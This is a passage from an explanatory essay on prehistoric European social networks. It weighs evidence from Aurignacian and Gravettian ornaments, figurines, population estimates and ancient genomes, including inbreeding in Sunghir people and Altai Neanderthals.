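The most ambitious attempt to find groups in this material is Vanhaeren and d'Errico's earlier study, *Aurignacian ethno-linguistic geography of Europe revealed by personal ornaments* (2006). They recorded which of 157 bead types were present at each of 98 sites, then used seriation to order the sites so that similar ones were next to each other. For example, if one site has bead types A and B, another has B and C, and a third has C and D, the second goes in the middle because it shares a type with each of the others. They also used correspondence analysis, which plots sites with similar beads close together, and then compared the results with a map.

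The sites formed 14 sets, each in its own part of Europe. The beads changed from one set to the next along an anticlockwise curve from the northern plains through western and southern Europe to the eastern Alps. Vanhaeren and d'Errico combined the sets into three larger groups. The northern group shared no bead types with the southeastern group, which covered the Rhône valley, Italy, Greece and Austria. The third group, in Spain and in western and southern France, shared some types with each of the other two.

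Vanhaeren and d'Errico argued that neither the ages of the sites nor the supply of materials could explain this arrangement, and concluded that it reflected different peoples with different languages. In 2011 they added that bead regions did not match stone toolmaking traditions. At Fumane in Italy and several French sites, people made stone tools in the earliest Aurignacian style, but their ornaments were more like those from neighbouring sites with later-style tools than those from distant sites with the same tools.

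If this interpretation is right, the Aurignacian looks like a case of the partial connectivity that Derex and Boyd proposed looking for. Neighbouring groups shared some types of bead, so they were probably in contact, but the beads of the most distant groups remained different.

### What other explanations predict

Regional differences in beads could arise in several ways, and each should leave a somewhat different pattern.

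| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Separate peoples | Beads change abruptly at a border, even between close neighbours, and the border lasts for generations |
| Distance alone | Similarity fades gradually, with no borders |
| Local supply | People mostly wear materials that are easy to get nearby |
| Change over time | Layers of different ages at one site have different beads |
| Routes of settlement | Sites along one route are similar, while neighbours settled from different directions are not |

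d'Errico and colleagues tested the effect of distance. For each pair of sites, they divided the number of bead types the sites shared by the total number found at either. Two sites with seven types each, two of them in common, have 12 types between them and score 2/12, or about 0.17. Across the whole Aurignacian, the correlation between differences in beads and distance was only 0.04, which could easily be due to chance. Sites within about 300 kilometres of each other were more alike than average, however, and those more than about 800 kilometres apart were less alike. This is not what we would expect if similarity faded steadily across the continent, though distance did matter locally.

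Ruling out a simple effect of distance doesn't prove there were borders, since patchy excavation and mixed dates could also hide the effect. D'Errico and colleagues used a computer to group Aurignacian and Gravettian sites by their beads, without using the sites' locations. The analysis produced only two clusters, one of them the 15 sites with many shells, and did not reproduce the 14 regional sets.

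Kovacevic, Shennan and colleagues, including Vanhaeren and d'Errico, used the 2006 data to test the ethnic interpretation more directly in *Simulating geographical variation in material culture* (2015). They ran one set of simulations in which groups interacted more with culturally similar groups, and another in which similarity made no difference. D'Errico and colleagues report that the team concluded that Aurignacian ornaments could not be used to identify ethnic groups. By 2025, d'Errico wrote more cautiously that ornaments may have reflected regional traditions, social roles and individual taste, and that these may not match larger cultural groups.

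#### Old collections and mixed dates

White and Normand object to the data themselves. Until the 1980s, excavators at some sites in southwestern France used dry sieves with holes of at least 5 millimetres. Comparison with modern wet sieving through a 1.5-millimetre mesh suggests that early excavations missed more than 90 percent of small objects. Many early excavators also failed to record which layer an ornament came from, so a single collection can contain beads that span several thousand years.

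White and Normand's work at Isturitz shows how a difference between sites can be mistaken for a border between two peoples. Most of the pierced teeth there came from wild cattle or bison, while Brassempouy, only 60 kilometres away, had none of these in its Aurignacian ornaments. But cattle and bison teeth were the majority only in the older layers at Isturitz. In the younger layers, most of the teeth came from other species, including foxes, deer and a human. Cattle and bison were as common as before among the food remains, so a change in the local animals doesn't explain the shift. White and Normand conclude that such changes invalidate the claim that regional differences remained stable.

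Vanhaeren and d'Errico had cited the same two sites in support of their view, because the *types* of ornament did not differ between layers. The 2006 study recorded only whether a type was present, so one cattle tooth counted as much as fifty, while White and Normand looked at proportions. A regional tradition could keep the same types of bead while the popularity of each type changed. But a study that records only presence is more vulnerable to coarse sieving, because losing a few beads can remove a rare type from a site's list. White and Normand have therefore shown that the 2006 map is unreliable in detail, but they have not ruled out regional traditions.

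#### Materials and routes

Local supply explains the choice of material for some ornaments at Isturitz cave, but not for its basket-shaped beads. People worked amber at the site, and its chemistry matches a source in the same part of France. Isturitz is also near outcrops of talc in the Pyrenees, but most of its basket-shaped beads, which are small and have a handle-like loop, are ivory or bone, as they are at sites in the Dordogne. At Brassempouy, about half of these beads are soft stone.

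The beads at Isturitz may have come from the north ready-made. White and Normand found about twenty there but only one unfinished example and no waste from making them, whereas Castanet had as much waste and unfinished work as finished beads. Animal remains suggest that people lived at Castanet in winter and at Isturitz in summer. The same families might have made beads in one place and lost them in the other, so the beads are not clear evidence of exchange between groups. White and Normand also warn that they excavated only a small part of Isturitz.

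*Reconstruction of human dispersal during Aurignacian on pan-European scale* (Shao, Wegener and colleagues, 2024) attributes the large-scale pattern to the routes settlers took. Its model uses climate and the locations of known sites to simulate people spreading from the Near East. The 2006 study had found that Germany and Austria shared no bead types, although they are neighbours. In the model, settlers reached them by different routes, so their bead traditions could have differed from the start, even if neither population used beads to set itself apart from the other.

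There is reasonably good evidence for regional traditions over distances of up to about 300 kilometres, but not for the claim that there were 14 peoples, each with its own language. Beads could vary by region because of ancestry, habit or regular visiting, even if people did not see their neighbours as foreigners.

### The double-perforated beads of the Swabian Jura

Carved beads are the best evidence for local styles, because the natural shape of the material constrained their makers less. When d'Errico and colleagues considered only fully carved Aurignacian ornaments, the sites fell into two main groups, one north of the Alps and along the Atlantic, and the other around the Mediterranean.

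Wolf and Conard (2015), in *Personal Ornaments of the Swabian Aurignacian*, report at least 600 mammoth ivory beads from caves in the Swabian Jura, an upland in southwestern Germany. The most common beads have two holes, and they interpret these as a sign of group identity. The supply of ivory can't explain the shape, since people in southwestern France carved ivory into basket-shaped beads. Many people in Swabia must have learned from one another how to make beads this way.

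Dating is again a weakness. Some of the beads come from well-separated layers at Hohle Fels, but others come from soil that excavators threw out of Vogelherd cave in 1931, so it is unclear whether the style lasted for a few generations or for thousands of years. The style also doesn't show how far people's contacts reached, because a small isolated population could develop its own type of bead as easily as a well-connected one.

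Other ornaments do suggest wider contacts. The upper Danube, where the Swabian caves are, shared distinctive ornaments with Belgium and other northern areas. In *Population dynamics and socio-spatial organization of the Aurignacian*, Isabell Schmidt and Andreas Zimmermann found no regular transport of stone between the upper Danube and these areas, and they suggest that individuals, rather than whole groups, made the long journeys. A visitor or a spouse could bring a necklace but too little flint to show up in such a study, so comparing stone alone may miss some of the contacts that matter most to the network hypothesis.

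### How many people were there?

Schmidt and Zimmermann also estimated how many people lived in western and central Europe during the Aurignacian. They first looked for areas where neighbouring sites were no more than 58 kilometres apart. They found 13 of these core areas, which covered about 7 percent of the 1.5 million square kilometres they studied.

They then estimated how much land one group used by drawing a boundary around each site and the sources of its stone. Dividing a core area by this figure gives the number of groups that could have lived there at once. They multiplied that number by 42.5, the average number of people at the largest seasonal camps of 16 forager peoples in historical records.

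In southwestern France, the core area was 31,430 square kilometres, and a typical group used 3,053 square kilometres. That makes 10.3 groups, or about 440 people. The same calculation for all 13 areas gives about 1,500 people. The study's summary gives a range of 800 to 3,300, but its detailed results range from 881 to 3,805.

The estimate depends heavily on how far stone travelled. If each group in southwestern France used only 985 square kilometres, the low end of the evidence, the region would have had about 1,360 people instead of 440. Schmidt and Zimmermann left out single pieces from distant sources, but any larger amounts that people obtained by exchange would make the estimate of each group's land too large and the population estimate too small.

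A population of 1,500 would be a problem for the ethnic interpretation of the beads, because dividing it among 14 peoples gives about 110 each, fewer than White's minimum of about 150. The comparison is rough, since the bead study included Greece and parts of Italy that the population estimate left out. The larger bead regions are more realistic as marriage networks. Schmidt and Zimmermann estimate 600 to 800 people in each of the two main ones in their study area, slightly more than Birdsell's typical Australian dialect group.

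A population of only 1,500 would also weaken arguments that Homo sapiens replaced Neanderthals, or became more inventive, because of large numbers. Spread over half a continent, so few people would have had to keep in touch with distant groups. But other methods give much higher figures. Shao and colleagues' model has about 60,000 people in a wider area by 41,000 years ago, 40 times as many. The estimates differ mainly because the model puts people wherever the climate was suitable, while methods based on sites assume that few or no people lived where archaeologists have found nothing. With 60,000 people, 14 separate peoples would have averaged more than 4,000 members each. Neither estimate is secure enough to support an argument that depends on the exact number.

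The figure of 1,500 is an average for the whole Aurignacian, most of which came after the Neanderthals had gone. Schmidt and Zimmermann used 87 sites from the early phase and 267 from the later one, and think that the population grew between them. The people who met the last Neanderthals therefore probably numbered fewer than 1,500. According to *Approaching prehistoric demography*, such estimates can also hide strong fluctuations. In Shao and colleagues' model, the population fell by about 40 percent during a cold period between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. Schmidt and Zimmermann left out sites that Neanderthals probably made, so their work doesn't show which species was more numerous.

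### Neanderthal ornaments

Neanderthals sometimes collected and coloured shells. Vanhaeren and d'Errico describe shells from two caves in southeastern Spain, then dated to about 50,000 years ago. Cueva de los Aviones contained three shells with natural holes and another with red pigment inside. A scallop shell from Cueva Antón had a hole of unknown origin and orange pigment on its pale outer side, while the inside was naturally red. The pigment is good evidence that Neanderthals gave these shells some special use, but the natural holes are weaker evidence that they wore them.

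The Châtelperronian has many more ornaments, especially at the Grotte du Renne in central France. If Neanderthals made them by copying Homo sapiens, that would be evidence that ideas could pass between the two species. Vanhaeren and d'Errico report that ornaments from the industries between the Middle and Upper Paleolithic, including the Châtelperronian, varied by region. If Neanderthals made these ornaments, some Neanderthals may have had regional styles.

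The older Neanderthal ornaments show no clear regional pattern, and there are too few to look for one with the methods used on 98 Aurignacian sites. Early excavators' coarse sieves would have missed small beads from both periods, but they still found many Aurignacian ones, so Neanderthals probably did wear durable ornaments less often. This need not mean that they knew fewer people. They also used pigments, possibly on their skin, and archaeologists cannot compare body paint between sites as they can beads.

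## The Gravettian: shared styles from France to the Russian Plain

The Gravettian culture, which followed the Aurignacian about 34,000 years ago, is famous for similar objects that people made thousands of kilometres apart, whereas the double-perforated beads of Swabia come from one small upland. Vignoles and colleagues (2021) list three features that Gravettian sites share from Portugal to the Don valley in western Russia: blades with one blunted edge, distinctive images, and more frequent burials than in earlier or later cultures. Many archaeologists have inferred from these similarities that a social network stretched across the continent. DNA from Gravettian skeletons complicates this idea, because people in western and central Europe who used many of the same kinds of object had partly different ancestors.

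### What Gravettian people had in common

The typical Gravettian stone tool is the Gravette point, a narrow blade with one long edge chipped steep and blunt. Many were probably parts of hunting weapons.

The best-known images are small figures of women, often called Venus figurines. Verpoorte (2000), in *Places of art, traces of fire*, follows them from Brassempouy and Lespugue near the Pyrenees, through the Grimaldi caves on the border of France and Italy, to Willendorf in Austria, Dolní Věstonice in Moravia, and Kostenki and Avdeevo in Russia. Some archaeologists extend the zone to Mal'ta in Siberia. Many of the figures have heavy breasts, small arms and tiny or missing feet. Workmen found the Dolní Věstonice figurine in July 1925, broken in two in a thick bed of ash. Its maker modelled it from a paste that the excavator, Karel Absolon, thought was wind-blown dust mixed with powdered bone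 and ivory. Figures of an owl, a bear and a reindeer's head in the same material lay nearby.

Gravettian people also buried some of their dead with ornaments. At the Cro-Magnon rock shelter in southwestern France, excavators in 1868 found several hundred ornaments among human skeletons, with red ochre on both. Baker, Rigaud and colleagues report in *Cro-Magnon personal ornaments revisited* that the shells came from the Atlantic coast and possibly also the Mediterranean. The people there may have obtained them by exchange or collected them on seasonal journeys. The only shell with a radiocarbon date is about 32,000 years old.

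### Figurines as signs of alliance

Clive Gamble, who thought that Neanderthals lived in small, closed networks, argued in 1982 that the figurines came from an open one. His argument, as Verpoorte summarises it, is that people who moved into harsher country lived far apart and needed alliances to get news of distant game and access to other groups' land and marriage partners. Following a common style helped maintain these alliances, so the area over which the figurines look alike gives an idea of how far the alliances reached. Gamble was not concerned with why the figurines depict women.

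The timing fits the argument, since Gamble dated the figurines to between 25,000 and 21,000 radiocarbon years ago (roughly 29,000 to 25,000 calendar years ago), when the climate was getting colder. He relied on the French archaeologist André Leroi-Gourhan for the claim that the figurines were similar. Leroi-Gourhan had called them "practically interchangeable", but he later described this unity as one case of something found in the art of all periods. Similarity alone is weak evidence of contact if sculptors who have never met can arrive at similar forms.

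Verpoorte objects that the comparison relies almost entirely on the figures' outlines and leaves out their material, their size, whether people broke them and where people left them. Figures that look alike may have had different meanings, as a Coca-Cola bottle does in an American restaurant and a Calcutta slum. A group of eight figurines from one dwelling at Dolní Věstonice included male and sexless figures as well as a woman. Another proposal is that the Grimaldi figurines were personal amulets for a safe pregnancy, in which case a woman could have copied her neighbour's amulet without forming an alliance.

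Gamble gives a good reason why people in a harsh climate would want distant allies, but the figurines would look much the same if the design had passed from one band to the next. Figurines found far from the source of their material would be better evidence of alliances, though they too could have been passed between neighbouring bands.

### One name for several industries

Some archaeologists doubt that the Gravettian was a single culture. Pesesse (2017), in *Is it still appropriate to talk about the Gravettian?*, notes that Dorothy Garrod proposed the name in 1938 and that French archaeologists did not widely adopt it until the 1980s. In many regions, archaeologists called a collection Gravettian because it differed from the Aurignacian layer underneath, rather than because it had clear characteristics of its own. Within western Europe, several types of stone object each have their own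 distribution.

| Object | Use | Main area |
|---|---|---|
| Font-Robert point | Unknown, possibly several | Belgium, Luxembourg and Germany, with few further south |
| Noailles burin | A tool for working various materials | Pyrenees, Aquitaine, southern Paris Basin and western Italy |
| Raysse burin | A core from which people struck small, sharp blades | Northern Aquitaine to the Paris Basin |

These industries do not all share the Gravette point. It is rare at sites with Noailles burins, and excavators found none at La Picardie, a site with Raysse burins. It also occurs in two later cultures, the Magdalenian and the Epigravettian. Pesesse therefore considers the point neither necessary nor sufficient to identify the Gravettian. He also finds no common Gravettian technology, because toolmakers varied widely in how they prepared their stone, struck blades and chose hammers.

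The borders of the Gravettian depend on which feature an archaeologist uses to define it. A definition based on burial customs includes some early sites on the Russian Plain, while one based on figurines can extend to Lake Baikal. Reynolds, who has worked mostly in eastern Europe, points out that many collections there from the same period are not Gravettian.

Pesesse's criticism applies to stone tools and does not explain away the likeness between figurines. But it does mean we can't treat all the sites mapped as "Gravettian" as one network. Pesesse also sees no evidence that Gravettian people were more mobile than Aurignacian people, so the stone evidence gives little support to the idea that their networks were larger.

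### Nine groups of ornaments

Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence from personal ornaments suggest nine distinct cultural groups*, used ornaments to look for regional groups. They collected records of 134 types of ornament from 112 sites, according to World Archaeology's *Identifying cultural groups in Gravettian Europe* (2024). The types were 79 kinds of shell, 26 kinds of tooth and 29 other objects, as Luntz (2024) reports in *Nine Distinct Cultures Of Ice Age Europe Revealed*. The sites ranged from Wales to Russia.

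Baker and colleagues analysed settlements and burials separately. They ordered the sites by shared ornament types, as Vanhaeren and d'Errico had done for the Aurignacian, and found six groups of settlements and three of burials. The burial groups were in eastern Europe, northern Italy and southern Italy. The widely reported total of nine cultures adds the two sets together, so the same people could be counted in both a settlement group and a burial group.

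The local supply of materials doesn't explain all the differences in ornaments. Baker told Live Science (*Prehistoric jewelry reveals 9 distinct cultures across Stone Age Europe*) that foxes and red deer lived all over Europe, but people wore fox canines mainly in the east and red deer canines mainly in the west. Eastern groups also preferred white materials such as ivory, while people south of the Alps chose brightly coloured shells and stones.

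#### Distance or borders?

Baker and colleagues compared differences in ornaments with the distance between sites, as d'Errico and colleagues did for the Aurignacian. Baker's team used a Mantel test, in which a result near 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

To help interpret the results, the team simulated 111 sites belonging to three groups. Each site had up to four of 135 possible bead types. The team varied whether the groups had separate territories and whether they preferred different beads.

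| Simulated territories | Simulated beads | Mantel result |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | No preferences | −0.01 |
| Slightly overlapping | 90 percent from the group's own set | 0.13 |
| Separate | Only from the group's own set | 0.35 |
| Scattered at random | Only from the group's own set | −0.01 |
| Separate | No preferences | −0.02 |

The results for the real settlements resembled the simulation with overlapping territories, while those for the burials resembled the simulation with strict borders. Baker and colleagues conclude that neighbouring groups borrowed some ornaments from one another in daily life but kept their burial ornaments distinct.

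These simulations cannot rule out distance as the main cause, because none includes beads that change gradually across the map with no borders. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that distance alone could in theory produce a high result like the one for the burials. They reject this explanation because the burial groups date from different times. According to Luntz, the eastern burials are from the Early and Middle Gravettian and the Italian ones from the Middle and Late. But the differences between the groups could then also reflect changes in burial fashion over time.

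#### Why graves differ more than settlements

In a second test, the groups accounted for 53 percent of the variation in ornaments among burials but only 14 percent among settlements. The published statistics imply samples of 25 burials and 87 settlements. At those sizes, dividing the burials into three groups at random would account for about 8 percent of the variation on average, and dividing the settlements into six would account for about 6 percent. The settlement groups therefore do better than chance, but not by much. Baker and colleagues had also used the same ornaments to form the groups, so the test was bound to favour those groups to some extent.

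Regional group explained more of the differences between settlements than time did. Among the settlements that Baker and colleagues could assign to the Early, Middle or Late Gravettian, regional group accounted for 15 percent of the variation and phase for 5.5 percent.

In Scientific American's *Ancient Jewelry Shows Ice Age Europe Had 9 Distinct Cultures* (2024), Baker explains the sharper burial groups by saying that "cultural differences crystallize better around things like funerary rites". This is reasonable, since mourners choose what goes into a grave. But settlements would probably look more mixed even if people followed equally strict rules in life, because the beads on a cave floor may come from many visits by different groups over centuries, while a grave records one event.

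A broad difference between east and west is the most secure result. The exact number of groups is much less certain, because d'Errico and colleagues later found two clusters.

### Two populations with Gravettian tools

Before 2023, the published Gravettian genomes came from central and southern Europe and suggested a single population. In *Palaeogenomics of Upper Palaeolithic to Neolithic European hunter-gatherers*, Posth, Yu and colleagues (2023) analysed 356 ancient genomes, including new ones from France and Spain, and found that two populations made Gravettian objects.

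The western population, named the Fournol cluster after a site in France, also included people from La Rochette and Ormesson in France and two caves in northeastern Spain. Its ancestry resembled that of people who had lived in Belgium during the Aurignacian, about 35,000 years ago. The other population, the Věstonice cluster, lived in Moravia, Austria and Italy. It descended partly from the same western branch as the Fournol cluster and partly from an eastern lineage related to the people of Sunghir in Russia.

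The main test compares how many genetic variants a person shares with each of two reference groups. If the person is equally related to both, the difference should be close to zero. Posth and colleagues treated a difference as significant only if it was more than three times its standard error. By this standard, everyone in the Fournol and Věstonice clusters was closer to their own cluster's reference group. Six people from Goyet in Belgium, who lived about 27,000 years ago, had extra genetic links to both groups. Posth and colleagues infer that people with Věstonice ancestry had moved west and had children with the western population.

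Burial customs followed the same division. The bodies of people in the Fournol cluster lay in caves, and some of their bones had marks made by humans. People with Věstonice ancestry were buried with ochre and with grave goods or ornaments, in the open in central Europe and in caves in Italy. This difference is significant because burial is one of the features that supposedly united the Gravettian. However, it applies only to people whose DNA has been studied. The Cro-Magnon dead, in the middle of the western area, also had ochre and ornaments.

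### Eastern ancestry in the southwest

In October 2026, Gelabert, Sawyer and colleagues reported in *Early Gravettian genomic data from Western Europe reveal population movements* that the two populations had probably mixed earlier and further west than the Goyet genomes suggested. A woman who lived about 30,000 years ago at Isturitz, in the western Pyrenees, had mostly Fournol ancestry but also some related to the Věstonice cluster. If her mixed ancestry came from a single episode of mixing, that episode happened between about 32,500 and 31,500 years ago, early in the Gravettian. The slightly older genome from Ormesson showed similar but less certain evidence of mixing.

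People from central or eastern Europe may have come west during the early Gravettian. Isturitz would be a plausible place to find their descendants, because it lies on the route into Spain and its rich collection of portable art suggests that different groups gathered there. Alternatively, the ancestry may already have been present in the west during the Aurignacian. Gelabert and colleagues point out two difficulties with this second explanation: the signal is missing from Aurignacian people in Belgium and from the later southwestern people whose genomes they examined. But nobody has yet published an Aurignacian genome from the southwest, so the question remains open.

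The same study includes a woman's tooth from Chufín cave in northern Spain, about 26,000 years old, and human DNA from soil at nearby El Mirón, about 22,000 years old. Both were closest to the Fournol cluster, which is good evidence that western ancestry persisted in the region but only weak evidence against the arrival of easterners. The Chufín tooth yielded about 20,000 usable genetic markers, compared with more than 450,000 from Isturitz, so a small eastern contribution could easily be missed. The El Mirón soil comes from a Solutrean layer, later than the Gravettian.

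Gelabert and colleagues also estimated the effective size of the populations that two of the genomes came from. This is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic diversity at the observed rate, and it is usually much smaller than the actual number of people. The estimates were 235 for Isturitz and 160 for Ostuni in southern Italy, the highest for any Gravettian individuals so far. People therefore shared Gravettian styles far beyond the circle in which they usually found partners.

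### Where ornaments and ancestry disagree

Many of the ornament groups match the genetic ones, but ScienceAlert describes two mismatches in the study by Baker and colleagues. Italy had two groups of ornaments but only one genetic population. In France and Belgium, people of different ancestry wore the same types of ornament.

The Italian case shows that related people can develop different customs. The Italian and Moravian dead also belonged to the same genetic cluster but wore different ornaments. Shared ancestry may therefore be weak evidence of who visited whom.

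France and Belgium provide the better evidence that ideas can travel without much intermarriage. But the Belgian people from Goyet were descended from both populations, so some marriages must have accompanied the exchange of ideas.

Such marriages were probably rare further west. If newcomers from the east had made up 1 percent of the parents in every western generation, about 63 percent of western ancestry would have been eastern after 100 generations, or roughly 2,500 years. The western population remained distinct for longer than that, so the average share of parents who came directly from the east must have been much less than 1 percent per generation, although people near the boundary may often have married across it. One visitor could still have introduced a new ornament to a whole region without leaving any descendants there.

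There are too few genomes to test this properly. Gelabert and colleagues count around 25 Gravettian individuals with genome data across nearly 10,000 years. According to Live Science, one of the eastern ornament groups has no genetic data, and the data for two groups in Iberia come from the same person.

### How much contact a shared style requires

A design can spread across a continent without anyone travelling far. Brassempouy and Kostenki are about 3,000 kilometres apart. If neighbouring bands lived 86 kilometres apart, as they would at a tenth of Binford's maximum density, a figurine design would have to pass between bands about 35 times to cover that distance. If it passed to the next band every 25 years, it would arrive in less than 900 years. The period Gamble gives for the figurines is more than four times as long.

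Keeping the design the same is harder, because copyists make small changes. After 35 rounds of copying, the last figurine could look quite different from the first. If the figurines are as alike as Gamble believed, people probably saw examples from other regions repeatedly or followed strict rules about how to make them. Some ornaments certainly travelled. An adolescent boy's grave in Italy contained materials from hundreds of miles away, according to Live Science.

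Most of the widely shared features are also easy to copy. Someone who sees a pierced fox tooth or a figurine can make a similar one, but can't work out the whole sequence of blows that produced a blade by looking at the finished piece. The complicated method of making blades from Raysse burins stayed within part of France. The Gravettian is therefore better evidence that people saw one another's belongings than that they taught one another difficult skills over long distances, which is the kind of contact Henrich's model requires.

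Gravettian figurines and burials are also too late to show that Homo sapiens had wider networks than Neanderthals when the two species met. Shared tool types would be a poor basis for that comparison. Archaeologists use the label "Mousterian" for Neanderthal stone tools across much of Europe and western Asia, but few would take this as evidence that a Neanderthal alliance network covered the same area.

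## Sunghir and the Neanderthal genomes: who mated with whom

Ancient DNA allows a more direct comparison of the two species than tool types do, because geneticists can measure both species in the same way. One well-preserved genome is enough to estimate how closely a person's parents were related. Several teams have used such estimates to argue that Neanderthals lived in small, inbred groups while Homo sapiens found partners across a wide network. Results from 2026 show that some Neanderthals did not live in such groups, including some who were in Europe when Homo sapiens arrived.

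### How a genome shows whether parents were related

People inherit one copy of each chromosome from their mother and one from their father. If the parents share an ancestor, both may pass on the same stretch of that ancestor's DNA, making the child's two copies identical there. Geneticists call such a stretch a run of homozygosity, and they describe DNA that matches because it came from one recent ancestor as identical by descent.

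When two half-siblings have a child, their shared parent has two copies of any point in the genome, and the half-siblings have a 1 in 2 chance of having inherited the same one. If they did, each has a 1 in 2 chance of passing it on. The child therefore receives the same copy twice with a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8, so about 12.5 percent of the child's genome should be identical by descent.

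First cousins are one generation further from their common ancestors, which adds two more factors of 1/2 and gives 1/32 for each ancestor. They share two grandparents, so the total for their child is 2/32, or about 6 percent. Double first cousins share all four grandparents, which brings the total back up to 12.5 percent. Individual children vary around these averages because parents pass on DNA in a fairly small number of large blocks.

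A small population can produce the same percentages without anyone choosing a close relative as a mate, because after enough generations everybody is related through many lines. In a closed population of N people who mate at random, the expected share after t generations is 1 − (1 − 1/2N)ᵗ. With 200 people, the share is 2.5 percent after ten generations and 9.5 percent after 40. With 50 people, it is 9.6 percent after ten generations, more than for a child of first cousins, and 33 percent after 40.

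Geneticists can often tell the two situations apart by the length of the runs. When a parent makes an egg or sperm, paired chromosomes exchange pieces, so stretches from an old ancestor are shorter than those from a recent one. Geneticists measure these stretches in centimorgans (cM). A stretch of 1 cM has about a 1 percent chance of breaking in each generation and is roughly a million DNA letters long. If the shared ancestor lived g generations before the child, the DNA passed through g generations on each side, and the average run is 50/g cM long. In a child of first cousins, runs from the cousins' shared grandparents average about 17 cM, while runs from an ancestor 20 generations back average 2.5 cM. Several very long runs suggest that the parents were close relatives, while many medium-length runs suggest that the population had been small for centuries.

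Researchers also estimate effective population size by comparing the runs with those in simulated populations, but this estimate does not show how many camps people lived in.

### Two boys in one grave at Sunghir

About 34,000 years ago, people at Sunghir, east of Moscow, buried a man and two children with ivory beads, spears, armbands and arctic fox teeth. The children lay head to head. The shaft of an adult's thigh bone, polished, hollowed out and filled with red ochre, lay beside one of them. Anthropologists had suspected inbreeding, because the skeletons shared some unusual features and one child showed signs of a possible congenital disease.

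For *Ancient genomes show social and reproductive behavior of early Upper Paleolithic foragers* (2017), Sikora, Seguin-Orlando and colleagues sequenced DNA from all four people. Both children were boys, although earlier researchers had identified one as a girl. No two of the four were third-degree relatives or closer, so the boys in the shared grave were not even first cousins. The boys and the person whose thigh bone was sequenced belonged to the same maternal and paternal lineages, so they probably had more distant ancestors in common.

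The runs of homozygosity in the Sunghir genomes were like those of recent foragers and matched a randomly mating population with an effective size of about 200. DNA shared between individuals gave a higher estimate, about 500, for two of the three pairs the researchers could compare. A separate model gave an estimate of 297 for one of the boys, with a range of 158 to 901. Sunghir's population was therefore small, but its members avoided mating with close relatives.

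They could hardly have done so within a single band, so Sikora and colleagues infer that people regularly found partners in other bands, as living foragers do. In those foragers' camps, a person's parents, children and siblings make up less than a tenth of the people.

The evidence about who lived with whom is weaker than the evidence about inbreeding. Only the two boys are known to have died at about the same time, and the man and the person whose thigh bone was found may have belonged to other groups. People with such rich graves may also have been unusual in their community. These doubts do not affect the runs of homozygosity, which reflect how closely each person's own parents were related, wherever they lived. But the evidence comes from one site, and most Neanderthals had disappeared about 6,000 years before these burials.

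### Small groups in the Altai

The people buried at Sunghir are usually contrasted with a Neanderthal woman from Denisova Cave in the Altai mountains of Siberia, who lived about 120,000 years ago. Her parents were as closely related as half-siblings, according to *Q&A*, a 2017 review of the Neanderthals' disappearance. Sikora and colleagues made the same comparison, but warned that she might have been an outlier and that, even if she was typical, nobody knew whether Neanderthals had different customs or were already dying out.

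More genomes from the Altai have since shown that she was fairly typical of the region. In *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure*, Massilani, Peyrégne and colleagues (2026) sequenced the genome of a man from the same cave who lived about 10,000 years later. They compared him with other people whose DNA is preserved well enough to measure runs accurately.

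| Individual | Approximate age (years) | Share of genome in runs over 2.5 cM |
|---|---|---|
| Neanderthal man, Denisova Cave | 110,000 | 24% |
| Neanderthal woman, Denisova Cave | 120,000 | 20% |
| Neanderthal woman, Chagyrskaya Cave, Altai | 80,000 | 20% |
| Neanderthal woman, Vindija Cave, Croatia | 50,000 | 14% |
| Denisovan female, Denisova Cave | 65,000 | 4% |
| Three early Homo sapiens | 45,000 to 7,000 | 1–6% |

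A child of half-siblings would have about 12.5 percent from that relationship alone. The 20 percent in the woman from Denisova Cave therefore suggests that her parents were also related through more distant ancestors, as would be expected in a population that had long been small. The man's genome also had very little variation. His two copies differed at about 1.2 of every 10,000 positions, compared with 6 to 8 in early Homo sapiens.

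Massilani and colleagues then simulated groups of different sizes that exchanged members at different rates. The three Altai Neanderthals fitted groups of fewer than 50 people. The Vindija woman, a western Neanderthal, fitted a larger group, as did a Homo sapiens man who lived in Siberia about 45,000 years ago.

#### The Chagyrskaya community

The most detailed evidence of a Neanderthal community comes from Chagyrskaya Cave, about 100 kilometres west of Denisova Cave. Skov, Peyrégne and colleagues (*Genetic insights into the social organization of Neanderthals*, 2022) identified 11 people there and two more at nearby Okladnikov Cave. The Chagyrskaya group included a father and his teenage daughter, and a boy and a female relative as closely related to him as an aunt or grandmother. Some of these people must have lived at the same time, and Skov and colleagues think all 11 belonged to one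 community. The cave's sediments date the community to between 59,000 and 51,000 years ago, but geneticists estimate that one member lived earlier, 80,000 years ago.

Eight of the people had enough DNA for the researchers to look for runs of homozygosity. Runs longer than 10 cM, which come mostly from about the last ten generations, made up between 1.6 and 14.9 percent of their genomes. Runs of 2.5 to 10 cM made up another 9.5 to 20.5 percent. All eight people had many runs, so Skov and colleagues conclude that the whole community was small. If just one couple had been close relatives, their child should have stood out from the others. The researchers found similar levels in mountain gorillas, which live in groups of 4 to 20 and seldom mate with close relatives.

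The researchers also compared mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers, with the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son. On average, two maternal lineages at Chagyrskaya shared an ancestor 4,348 years earlier, while two paternal lineages shared one only 446 years earlier. We would expect this difference if men stayed where they were born and women arrived from elsewhere, bringing new maternal lineages. In the best-fitting simulations, the community had 20 members, and 60 to 100 percent of the women had come from another community.

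A few men fathering most of the children could also have produced this difference. That explanation required a community of 300 people and scored 7.4 on a standard measure where lower is better, compared with 6.2 for female migration. By the usual conversion, it is about half as well supported as migration, so the genetic data alone do not rule it out. Skov and colleagues prefer migration partly because other evidence, including footprints, suggests that Neanderthal communities had 3 to 60 people.

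If they are right, the most inbred Neanderthals we know about were not cut off from their neighbours, because most of the mothers had grown up elsewhere. One person at Okladnikov had mitochondrial DNA identical to that of a boy at Chagyrskaya, which also suggests a link between the two communities. Marriages between communities may have done little to reduce inbreeding because the neighbouring communities were also small and already related to one another. The Altai evidence therefore supports a small pool of partners better than it supports a lack of outside contact.

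The Altai evidence is also a poor guide to the Neanderthals whom Homo sapiens replaced in Europe. The Altai was at the eastern edge of the Neanderthals' range, and the two individuals from Denisova Cave lived about 70,000 years before Neanderthals disappeared. Massilani and colleagues suggest that the region may not have been able to support larger groups at that time.

### Thorin and the question of 50,000 years of isolation

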